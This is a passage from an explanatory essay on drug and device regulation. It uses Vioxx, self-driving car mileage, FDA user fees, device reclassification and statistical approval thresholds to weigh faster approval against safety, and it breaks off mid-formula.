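The answer came from APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. Among 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. The trial ended early, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

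If the two groups were about equal in size, 3.6 percent of the Vioxx patients had such an event and 2.0 percent of the others did. That is one extra event for every 65 people on the drug, so the harm was not rare. If Vioxx had caused a distinctive harm such as blue skin at that rate, a trial of 200 people would probably have revealed it. Extra heart attacks are much harder for doctors to spot, as in the example of the blood pressure tablet.

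By then, millions of people had taken Vioxx. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated the drug may have caused up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. They extrapolated from studies of smaller groups, and the true figure could be well below their estimate. Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle about 30,000 lawsuits.

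VIGOR, a trial of Vioxx, was already large, and the trial that settled whether the drug was dangerous had only a third as many patients. Vioxx is therefore poor evidence that trials before approval are too small, though people often cite it as proof. Merck and the FDA lacked a placebo group and the will to follow up a bad result. More volunteers would not have solved missing data either. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes an article that left out some of the deaths in another Merck trial of Vioxx.

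### What larger trials cannot fix

Some harms take years to appear, and only longer trials can detect them. A 24-week trial cannot detect a harm that starts in the second year of treatment, whether it has 500 patients or 50,000. For any claim that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how long researchers followed the patients and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

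Users also differ from trial volunteers. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* reports that participants in ADAPT, a trial of whether two painkillers could prevent Alzheimer's disease, were well educated and had little heart disease. It argues, reasonably, that this matters only if the drug affects such people differently. Even if it doesn't, it can harm many more people in a group whose usual risk is higher. A drug that doubles the risk of a heart attack causes two extra attacks a year among 1,000 people whose usual yearly risk is 0.2 percent, and 20 among 1,000 people whose usual yearly risk is 2 percent.

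Other products that people use can also make a danger harder to find. A trial of Celebrex, a rival to Vioxx, showed no extra danger to the heart. But patients in the trial could take low-dose aspirin, and some of the comparison group took ibuprofen, which researchers later suspected of weakening aspirin's protection. That made it hard to isolate Celebrex's own effect. A larger trial could in principle test each combination, but few volunteers may use any given one. If 2 percent of 3,000 volunteers also take a certain heart drug, only 60 people are testing that combination. If none of them is harmed, the rule of three can rule out only a risk above 5 percent.

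The dangers of misuse are even harder to find in a drug trial, because researchers try to prevent misuse. They choose the patients, set the dose and check that people follow it. At home, someone may double the dose on a bad day or give leftover tablets to a pregnant relative. A trial ten times larger under the same supervision would reveal almost nothing about this. The dangers of misusing AI models are similarly hard to find through testing.

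### How many miles would a self-driving car need?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

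Even a safe car would probably fail that test. A car as safe as a human driver would be involved in an average of three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. A car twice as safe would pass 22 percent of the time. A regulator that required a perfect record would therefore reject most cars worth having.

Allowing for some deaths makes the test fairer but much longer. If the cars were in truth 20 percent safer than people, a company would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of proving it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. If they were only 5 percent safer, it would need 215 billion. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a 20 percent improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles to prove. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving alone,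 and recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. (Whether small early risks are worth accepting for larger later gains is the subject of a model by Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*.)

Ten years later, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has almost reached the first target, but by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million of them in the last three months. By its own figures, its cars were in 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have been in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million miles and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

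Waymo still has too few miles to measure deaths separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) points out. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died when another car hit him, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. If that counts as the one death in the record, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report. Waymo's cars probably do cause fewer deaths, given the large fall in serious crashes, but there is not yet enough data on deaths to confirm it.

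Cars also pose a problem that pills do not, because every software update and every change in where they drive could make the earlier miles a poor guide to their safety (Koopman 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). A company that restarted its count of miles after each update would never finish, but if it never restarted, it would be relying on the record of a car it no longer operates.

### When to test longer and when to monitor

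A longer or larger trial is most worthwhile for a serious harm that is fairly common but looks like ordinary illness, because only a comparison group reveals it. At the rate in APPROVe, a million people taking Vioxx for as long as the trial's patients did would have had about 15,000 extra clotting events. A placebo trial of 2,600 people is a small burden compared with that harm, and an early warning like VIGOR's is a good reason to require one.

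Post-release monitoring suits rare harms that are easy to recognise, such as sudden liver failure in healthy young adults. Suppose a drug causes this in 1 user in 10,000, doctors report one case in ten, and the regulator acts on the tenth report. The drug would harm about 100 people before the regulator stepped in, rather than the 1,000 it would harm if ten million people took it. A trial of 30,000 people would probably find the harm after about three cases, but everyone who needed the drug would have to wait.

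Monitoring can also use comparison groups. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study that regulators required for an inhaled painkiller already in use. If none of the 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the risk below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they added a similarly sized group of patients on other treatments and a further group of 10,000. The FDA has also monitored drug safety through its Sentinel programme since 2008.

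For harms that take years to appear, the best compromise is usually to approve the drug and keep following the trial's volunteers. Holding back every drug for ten years would be far too cautious, since most of them cause no such harm. But millions of people may have taken the drug by the time the first cases appear, and withdrawing it will not help them.

Monitoring works only if somebody counts the harms and acts on them. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the current crash data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The warning about Vioxx was public in late 2000, but the drug stayed on sale for almost four more years.

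## What happened when approval was made faster or easier

Around 1990, the average successful drug application took more than two years. Congress then changed the system, and Vioxx later reached American pharmacies about six months after Merck applied to sell it. Researchers still disagree about whether the change did more good than harm.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies agreed to pay fees toward the review of their applications, and the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in 1993 and $573,500 by 2004, on top of yearly fees for factories and products. The fees eventually covered about half the cost of drug review. The FDA promised to act on 90 percent of priority applications within six months and 90 percent of standard ones within 12 months, later shortened to 10. Acting could mean sending the company a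 list of problems to fix, so approval could still take much longer.

The law provided money for extra staff, which can shorten the queue without shortening the review of any one drug. It also set a deadline, which can make reviewers stop before they have finished.

### What five months were worth

In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues tried to measure the law's benefits and harms on one scale. They began with 662 new drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2002. The average time to approval fell from 28 months in 1987–92 to 19 months in the first five years of the law and 16 months in the next five, but it had already been falling by about 2 percent a year before the law. They estimated how long each drug would have taken without the law, allowing for that trend and for differences between diseases and between priority and standard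 drugs.

They then took the 284 drugs with sales figures and moved each drug's sales later by the estimated delay to calculate what they would have been worth without the law. Discounted at 3 percent a year, the sales were worth $1,149 billion with the law and $1,134 billion without it. The difference is 1.3 percent, which at that discount rate means the whole estimated benefit comes from selling the drugs an average of about five months earlier.

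After paying the fees and the cost of making the drugs, the companies gained about $11 billion, or $39 million per drug. Larger rewards should have encouraged companies to develop more drugs, but the estimate does not count any extra drugs that resulted.

The gain to patients is harder to measure, because nobody records the most that a patient would have paid. Philipson and colleagues estimated it under two assumptions. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, patients gain half as much as the company while the patent lasts and much more once generics arrive, which adds up to $19 billion. If the company captures the drug's whole value until the patent expires, patients gain $7 billion. Adding the companies' share brings the total gain to $31 billion under the first assumption and $18 billion under the second.

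Finally, they divided the total by $100,000, their assumed value for one extra year of life, and got 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. This figure is a sum of money converted into years of life, not a count of patients who lived longer, so it depends on the assumed value. At $300,000 per life-year, which they also considered, the same total converts to 60,000 to 103,000 life-years.

### Counting the deaths

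To estimate the harm, Philipson and colleagues looked at nine drugs that companies submitted under the new law and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed that the FDA would never have approved any of the nine without the law, and that none of the drugs had helped any patients. Both assumptions count heavily against the law. They then added up the 3,252 deaths reported to the FDA and estimated how long each victim would otherwise have lived. The total loss was about 55,600 life-years, worth $4.4 billion, which they called an extreme upper bound.

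The true number of deaths could be higher than the number reported, because most deaths from a drug go unreported. Often nobody suspects the drug. The FDA warns against using these reports to calculate how often a drug causes harm. The reports attribute 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, but David Graham and his colleagues put the number at 40,000 to 60,000.

If each person who died lost 16 years of life, as in Philipson and colleagues' data, Graham's range implies 650,000 to 970,000 lost life-years. At $100,000 each, discounted in the same way as the benefits, those years are worth $50 billion to $74 billion. The harm from Vioxx alone would then have outweighed the benefit of getting hundreds of other drugs to patients sooner. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that Graham's estimate of deaths came from a mathematical model. But even with 20,000 deaths, the lost life-years would be worth about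 $25 billion, in the middle of the range of estimated benefits.

Vioxx was on sale for 64 months. If the FDA had approved it a year later and Merck had still withdrawn it when it did, patients would have had it for 52 months, so roughly a fifth of these deaths would be due to the 1992 law. The loss from those deaths would be $9 billion to $14 billion, less than even the low estimate of the gain.

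The law is probably not to blame for most of the deaths, because a slower review probably would not have stopped Vioxx or made Merck run a long placebo trial first. The FDA did not demand such a trial even after the warning from VIGOR, and more time would not have helped much if the agency was unwilling to act on a warning.

So the law probably did more good than harm, but not by the comfortable margin that Philipson and colleagues reported. At $300,000 per life-year, a fifth of the Vioxx deaths would cost $28 billion to $42 billion, and the law would at best roughly break even. (That comparison is hard on the law, since it puts a high price on lost years of life but values the benefits by what buyers paid.)

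Philipson and colleagues also checked whether companies withdrew more drugs after 1992. They found no clear change, with 2 to 3 percent of new drugs withdrawn both before and after. But they concede that the comparison could easily miss a real increase because withdrawals are so rare.

Withdrawals are also a crude measure, because a drug can turn out to be dangerous and stay on sale. The economist Mary Olson used reports of adverse reactions instead, and argued in several papers between 2002 and 2008 that faster reviews had made new drugs less safe. Many reactions go unreported, but this matters less for her comparison as long as doctors report about the same share of reactions to drugs with fast and slow reviews.

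### Drugs approved just before a deadline

If deadlines make reviewers stop too early, drugs approved just before a deadline should have more safety problems than other drugs. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on an American label. They found that 14 percent of the drugs approved just before a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of the others.

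The FDA could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, an official at the agency's drug centre, added that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that Janet Woodcock said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and that the deadlines were only guidelines.

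Carpenter published a correction in July. He admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that in the revised figures, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems (about 13 drugs), compared with 5 percent of the 226 others (about 11). At the lower rate, only four or five of the 88 would have had problems. The failed replication exposed real errors, but correcting them reduced the gap only from 11 percentage points to 10.

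Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But reviewers do not choose approval dates at random. A drug with worrying data may cause long arguments inside the agency, which would make a decision close to the deadline more likely. Such a drug may also be more likely to cause problems later, even if the deadline did not affect the review.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with data covering more years in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). Approvals bunched together just before the deadlines, and those drugs again had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines were harming the final discussions, in which officials settle the label and plan how to manage the risks. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines could still do more good than harm, since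 patients get every drug sooner.

The deadline effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain, at about nine extra drugs with serious problems in 13 years. It counts against rigid deadlines more than against the fees, because an agency can hire more reviewers and still let them miss a deadline when a drug worries them. Early in 2008, the FDA official in charge of new drug reviews allowed his managers to miss a deadline if they had to.

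### Medical devices moved to a lighter class

The 1992 law made reviews faster but did not lower the standard of proof. Medical devices are a better test of what happens when a regulator asks for less evidence. The FDA sorts them into three classes. A Class III device generally needs full approval based on clinical evidence. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For most Class I devices, the company just registers its factory. In a survey of 204 companies, most of them young, the FDA's requirements cost an average of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

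The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a less strictly regulated class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types that the agency moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses. He also studied a larger number that it moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998, such as ventilator tubing. He left out moves from Class III to Class II that companies had requested, since a company may ask when it already has a product waiting.

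Patents and devices were becoming more common anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of the change of class. In an invented example, patents for a reclassified type rise from 8 a year to 25, while patents for similar types rise from 8 to 13. Subtracting the increase of 5 from the increase of 17 leaves 12 patents a year that the change of class may have caused.

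The answer depends on which types count as similar, so Rogers used three comparison groups:

- Matched types had similar numbers of patents, devices or injuries in the five years before the move, but the FDA never reclassified them. He prefers this group.
- Related types treat similar conditions and carry similar risks. Extended-wear contact lenses, for example, stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved.
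- Later types went through the same change of class, but only after the study period ended.

The table gives the results for the matched types. "Could be chance" means that chance alone would produce an estimate that large more than one time in 20.

| Average per device type | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: change | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
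| Patents a year | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (could be chance) |
| New devices submitted a year | 0.95 | +3.0 | no data | no data |
| New firms filing patents a year | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Price of procedures using the device | $1,653 | +6% (could be chance) | $147 | −27% |
| Reported hospitalisations a year | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths a year | 0.08 | +0.9 (could be chance) | 0.21 | −0.4 (could be chance) |

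Moving a type of medical device from Class III to Class II led companies to submit about four times as many new devices. Submissions jumped at once, partly because companies had already developed some products or were selling them in Europe, while patents rose gradually as new research got under way. Firms with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850 percent, and those with the most by about 50 percent. Later patents cited the new ones more often, and investors valued the new ones more highly, so companies were not just filing more trivial patents.

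The move from Class II to Class I removed a smaller barrier and had a smaller effect. The related and later comparison groups give larger increases in patents, of 32 to 35 a year, which are unlikely to be chance. There are no figures for new devices because companies no longer had to submit such devices for review. Prices fell by 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, or about 27 percent, though Rogers describes the fall as 32 percent. He used a language model to link devices to the procedures that use them. When he instead used links made by professional medical coders, the fall was about 13 percent.

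### Did the devices become more dangerous?

Rogers concludes that severe injuries did not increase after either kind of move, but his figures suggest that hospitalisations probably did increase after the moves from Class III to Class II. In the matched comparison, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, from a starting point of 0.25, and the rise was statistically significant. The other two comparisons give almost identical estimates, 2.9 and 3.1 a year, but these are less precise and not statistically significant.

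This does not prove that the devices became more dangerous to use. Four times as many new devices were arriving, so more patients were probably using them, and total injuries can rise with use even if the risk to each patient stays the same. Dividing injuries by the number of procedures would help, but Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to procedures, too few for a useful answer.

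The results for moves from Class II to Class I have the opposite problem of looking too good. The estimated fall was 1.8 hospitalisations a year, in device types that had averaged 0.14 a year. A device type can't lose more hospitalisations than it had, so most of the estimate must come from a rise in reports about the comparison types.

*Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler's response to an earlier version of the study, offers an explanation. The FDA's injury database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of the moves to Class I took place, so numbers from before and after that year measure different things. If manufacturers filed more reports about the comparison types for some unrelated reason, the reclassified types would look safer even if they hadn't changed.

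The December 2025 version answers part of this criticism. Serious injuries reported by people other than manufacturers also fell. For some device types, Rogers could divide injuries by the number of procedures, and the improvement remained. Recalls of the reclassified types eventually fell to about half the level of the comparison types, though this gap appeared only about seven years after the move, and there are no recall data from before it. These checks make it unlikely that moving devices to Class I did much harm, but they are weaker evidence that it made the devices safer.

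Fiedler also doubts that the results apply widely. The FDA moves a device out of Class III because it thinks the risks are manageable, so the devices it moved are quite unlike the ones it left there. Rogers accepts that his estimates apply only to the safer devices within each class.

### When lawsuits can replace review

Rogers thinks fear of lawsuits made the Class I devices safer. In the early 1990s, courts often protected makers of Class II devices from lawsuits because the FDA had cleared the devices for sale. When a device moved to Class I, its maker no longer had to go through review but lost this protection.

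Large companies responded the most, as this explanation predicts. Their chance of patenting at least one safety improvement more than doubled, while small companies responded less and had a smaller fall in injuries. A small company has less to lose because bankruptcy limits what it pays. For example, a start-up with $5 million in assets might sell a device that has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so a $1 million redesign that removed the danger would be well worth it. But the start-up can't pay more than $5 million, so its expected payment is only $50,000 and it would save money by skipping the redesign. A company with $10 billion in assets could have to pay for all the harm, so the redesign would be cheaper for it than the expected payment.

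In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 more device types from Class II to Class I. Court rulings had already removed most of their legal protection, so the move barely changed the risk of being sued. Rogers found no significant change in injuries or recalls, and he takes this as evidence that lawsuits caused the earlier improvement. But the result also fits Fiedler's explanation that the earlier improvement may have been only a change in reporting, since reporting didn't change much in 2015. Under either explanation, the FDA stopped reviewing these devices without a detectable loss of safety, and the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years.

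Lawsuits are much less likely to replace review for a novel product, because they work best when everyone knows how a product fails. The maker of a hospital bed knows that a side rail can trap a patient, so it can test for that, and a court can ask whether it did. The maker of a new kind of implant may not know which part will fail, or whether it will fail in one year or ten, so even if it fears having to pay damages, it may not know what to fix.

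Looser rules also attract small companies, which lawsuits deter least. In Rogers's data, the smallest firms increased their patenting the most after both kinds of move. He suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, because an insurer with its own money at stake would insist on precautions. This could work for hospital beds, but insurers would struggle to price a danger that nobody has seen yet.

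### Generic drugs and COVID-19 vaccines

Generic drugs are among the most mature medical products, since patients have often taken the same substance for more than a decade. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022) found that more companies entered the market and prescription drug prices fell after Congress renewed the user fees for generics in 2017 and made it easier for companies to sell generics.

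Cheaper generics give companies less reason to develop new drugs, because they expect more competition after their patents expire. This lowers V in the development rule. Mulligan combined a model of the industry with historical data on entry, and estimated that the benefits of competition more than made up for the lost innovation, especially after 2016. The estimate depends on the model, since nobody can observe the drugs that companies decided not to develop. The safety risk was small because a generic relies on the original drug's record.

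COVID-19 vaccines were new, yet Mulligan estimates that their accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for both health and the wider economy. Delay would have been exceptionally harmful because the vaccines also protected unvaccinated people, by slowing the spread of the disease, and helped businesses reopen. An extra month of review would have been worthwhile only if it prevented an enormous amount of harm.

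Mulligan adds that before the FDA approves a treatment, many people turn to substitutes outside its control, which may be useless or dangerous. A fair estimate of the harm from delay should include the harm from these substitutes. That harm may be close to zero for a new blood pressure tablet, since good approved drugs already exist, but it could be large in a pandemic with no approved vaccine.

### Where loosening cost little safety

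Fees for generics and for new drugs shortened the wait for a decision, and extra reviewers can do this without reducing the evidence required. This is the safest way to make approval faster or easier, as long as reviewers can still miss a deadline when they have doubts. Lowering the standard of evidence is riskier, and how much it reduces safety seems to depend on how well people already understand the product.

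Rogers tried to measure this using how long each type of device had existed before the FDA moved it to a lower class. After the move, serious injuries tended to make up a larger share of reported problems for younger types and a smaller share for older types. The dividing line was about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and about 63 years from Class II to Class I. More than 80 percent of the types now in Class III are over 30 years old, which would make them candidates for lighter review.

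These ages are unreliable as cut-offs. The first is based on only a few device types, and when Rogers measured safety by the number of serious injuries instead of their share, neither trend was clear enough to rule out chance. Age is also only a rough guide to how well people understand a device. A 40-year-old device that few doctors use, and whose failures nobody records, may be less well understood than a popular 20-year-old one.

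Somebody also has to notice the harm and be able to act on it. If a hospital bed injures a patient, the patient could sue, because the cause is obvious and the maker can usually pay. With Vioxx, it took years for anyone to notice the harm and act on it, and so many people took the drug that the harm from one mistake could outweigh the benefits of several years of faster approvals.

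## How to weigh fewer, safer products against more, riskier ones

In an invented example, a regulator with a loose rule approves 90 good products and 10 harmful ones. With a strict rule, it approves 68 good ones and 2 harmful ones. The strict rule keeps out 8 harmful products, but also 22 good ones. If each good product would give its users 1,000 extra years of life in total, blocking the 22 loses 22,000 life-years. The strict rule is better only if the 8 harmful products would have taken away more than that, an average of more than 2,750 life-years each.

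| Life-years lost to each harmful product | Net result of the loose rule | Net result of the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80,000 | 66,000 |
| 2,750 | 62,500 | 62,500 |
| 10,000 | −10,000 | 48,000 |

The choice between the rules affects only the 30 products that the strict rule would keep out. Of those 30, 8 are harmful, or 27 percent, compared with 10 percent of all products released under the loose rule.

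The break-even figure of 2,750 is also an average, and a single disaster can raise an average a lot. If seven of the eight harmful products each cause a loss of 500 life-years and the eighth causes a loss of 20,000, the total loss is 23,500 and the strict rule is better, even though the harm from a typical harmful product is smaller than the benefit from a good one.

### When to approve a single product

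The same reasoning gives a rule for one product. Let p be the probability that it is harmful, B the benefit if it is good and L the loss if it is harmful. Approving it gains (1 − p) × B on average and loses p × L, so the regulator should approve if

p < B / (B + L)

With a benefit of 1,000 and a loss of 2,750, the cut-off is 1,000 ÷ 3,750, or 26.7 percent. This equals 8 in 30, the share of harmful products at which the two rules gave the same result.

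If a harmful product does as much damage as a good one does good, the regulator should approve any product that is more likely to be good than harmful. If it does nine times as much damage, the regulator should approve only products with less than a 10 percent chance of being harmful. A regulator who insists on being 99 percent sure that a product is good is acting as if a harmful product did 99 times as much damage as a good one does good.

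To estimate p from a trial result, the regulator also needs some idea of what share of the candidates work. Suppose 1,000 candidate drugs go through a trial that 90 percent of working drugs and 2.5 percent of inert ones pass. If 500 of the candidates work, 450 working drugs and about 12 inert ones pass, so fewer than 3 percent of the successes are inert. If only 100 work, 90 working drugs and about 22 inert ones pass, and the inert share rises to 20 percent.

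### Turning the rule into a threshold for trials

Regulators usually skip that estimate and fix the chance that an inert drug will pass. The convention for a single trial is 2.5 percent. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls such conventions arbitrary and reviews an alternative that goes back to the statisticians Savage and Lindley. They proposed choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates:

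ω × α + β

Here α is the chance that an inert drug passes, β is the chance that a working drug fails, and ω is how many times worse it is to approve an inert drug than to reject a working one. (If inert and working drugs are not equally common, ω has to reflect that too.)

Grieve's example is a trial of a drug for restless legs, with 64 patients in each group. At the usual threshold of 2.5 percent, a working drug would fail the trial about 19 percent of the time. If approving an inert drug is three times as bad as rejecting a working one, the best threshold is 3.6 percent, and a working drug then fails 15 percent of the time. This change reduces the weighted sum of the two error rates by only about 3 percent, so the usual threshold does little harm here. By the same formula, 2.5 percent would be the best threshold if approving an inert drug were 4.7 times as bad.

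The convention does more damage when the disease is deadly, according to Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* They calculated the best threshold for 25 leading causes of death in the United States. Their model needs these inputs:

- The harm to each patient who takes an ineffective drug with side effects, c₁. They set it at 0.07 for every disease, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), using American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment.
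- The loss to each patient if the regulator rejects a drug that works, c₂. They set it equal to the severity of the disease, which they calculated by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who have the disease or died of it.
- The number of patients with the disease, N, and the number of volunteers in each half of the trial, n.
- The chance that the drug works, which they set at 50 percent.

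The expected cost to patients is then

½ × (c₁Nα + c₁n) + ½ × (c₂Nβ + γnc₂N)

The first bracket applies if the drug does not work. It is the harm to patients if the regulator approves the drug, plus the harm to volunteers who take it in the trial. The second bracket applies if the drug works. It is the loss to patients if the regulator rejects the drug, plus the loss from delay while the trial runs. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so for a trial with 1,000 people in each half, the loss from delay is 4 percent of the loss from never getting the drug. They then searched for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected loss.

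| Disease | Severity | Volunteers in each half of the trial | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

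The best threshold was looser than 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for the other five. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the published version, gives 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which leaves the conclusion unchanged.

The threshold for pancreatic cancer is so loose because, in the model, missing a good drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a bad one. Suppose the trial, with 1,027 people per half, were run on 1,000 ineffective drugs and 1,000 effective ones. At the usual threshold, the regulator would approve 25 of the ineffective drugs and reject about 191 of the effective ones. At 27.9 percent, it would approve 279 ineffective drugs and reject only 12 effective ones. The looser threshold lets in 254 more bad drugs but saves about 179 good ones,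 so it does much less total harm in the model.

### How far to trust 27.9 percent

The weakest part of the calculation is the size of the loss from missing a good drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo set this loss equal to the severity of the disease, which assumes that an effective drug removes the whole burden of pancreatic cancer. Yet they also assume that the drug has only a small effect, improving the trial's main measurement by an eighth of a standard deviation. If the drug removed a tenth of the burden instead, the best threshold for a trial of the same size would be about 8 percent.

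The result also depends on the assumption that half of all candidates work. If one in five works, the best threshold for the same trial is about 14 percent, and with both changes it is about 3 percent, close to the conventional 2.5 percent. Later applications of the method to cancer assumed that an effective drug adds only some months of life, and still produced thresholds far above 2.5 percent for advanced cancers. They also allowed for slow recruitment, which makes a large trial a long delay for patients with little time left. The general conclusion that deadlier diseases justify looser thresholds is much more secure than any particular number.

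The model also leaves out drugs like Vioxx, which work but are dangerous. It treats a drug as either effective or harmful, so its thresholds apply only to evidence that a drug works. The 27.9 percent threshold therefore doesn't mean that a 27.9 percent chance of missing a lethal side effect is acceptable.

Averages across a whole disease can also mislead. The average severity of prostate cancer is low partly because good treatments exist and many men live with it for years. But a man whose cancer has spread and no longer responds to treatment is more like a pancreatic cancer patient, and the same method would set a looser threshold for his drug.

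### Asking patients what they would accept

Death and disability statistics don't show how much risk patients would accept for a given benefit. In a discrete-choice experiment, researchers measure this by asking people to choose between hypothetical treatments. If patients are equally happy with a safer device and with one that adds a year of life but raises the risk of death by 3 percentage points, then 3 points is the most added risk they would accept for that year.

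Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) surveyed heart failure patients in this way in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*. The imaginary devices differed in the risk of death and complications and in how many extra years they gave, either at the patient's current level of physical ability or at a better one. They used the answers to set the model's two losses, one for approving a device that brings risks without benefits and one for rejecting a device that works. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best threshold was 3.2 percent. It could fall below 2.5 percent for more cautious patients or riskier devices.

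Device companies helped pay for the study and employed several of the researchers. The FDA also contributed funding and employed others. A company would generally prefer a looser threshold, so it is reassuring that the result was close to the conventional one.

The same approval threshold still has to apply to patients who disagree about how much risk to accept. One reason to give extra weight to patients who would accept more risk is that they cannot buy a rejected device, whereas cautious patients can refuse an approved one. But this argument assumes that cautious patients understand the risk. If they take approval to mean that a device is safe, a looser threshold exposes them to a risk they would have refused.

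### The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials

In January 2026 the FDA published nonbinding draft guidance on a different way to judge trials, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A Bayesian analysis starts with what earlier evidence suggests about a drug, called the prior, and updates it with the results of the new trial. This gives a probability that the drug works, which is the number the approval rule requires.

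For example, researchers testing a drug in children might decide to count earlier studies in adults as equivalent to 20 patients, of whom 8 improved. If 18 of 30 children improve in the new trial, the combined estimate is 26 out of 50, or 52 percent, instead of the 60 percent from the children alone. The FDA expects these methods to be especially useful for rare and childhood diseases, which have few patients to enrol.

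*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that a company can call a trial successful if the probability that the drug's effect exceeds some worthwhile amount reaches a threshold, c. The company can set c so that an inert drug passes no more often than under the usual standard. If the FDA agrees, the company can instead set c using a measure such as the probability of making the correct decision.

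In the invented example, the regulator should approve a product if the probability of harm is below 26.7 percent, so c would be 73.3 percent. The second route allows c to be chosen this way. Maximising the probability of a correct decision would give a different value, because it treats the two errors as equally bad.

The statistician Andrew Gelman and his co-authors welcome the draft in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (Gelman, 2026). They note that it still requires the usual control of false approvals when the prior contains little information. When the prior contains a lot, they argue, it makes less sense to judge a trial by what would happen if the drug had no effect, since earlier evidence may already count against that assumption. Other statisticians, including Scott Evans and Thomas Fleming, worry that priors chosen by companies will make the results less objective. Gelman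 answers that companies should justify the prior openly and also show the results without it. That would expose an optimistic prior, but reviewers would still have to be willing to reject it.

### A loose threshold attracts weak drugs

Strict testing discourages companies from bringing inert drugs to trial, but a loose enough threshold makes the gamble profitable. If the trial costs C, approval is worth R and an inert drug passes with probability τ, the company's expected profit on the inert drug is

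τR − C

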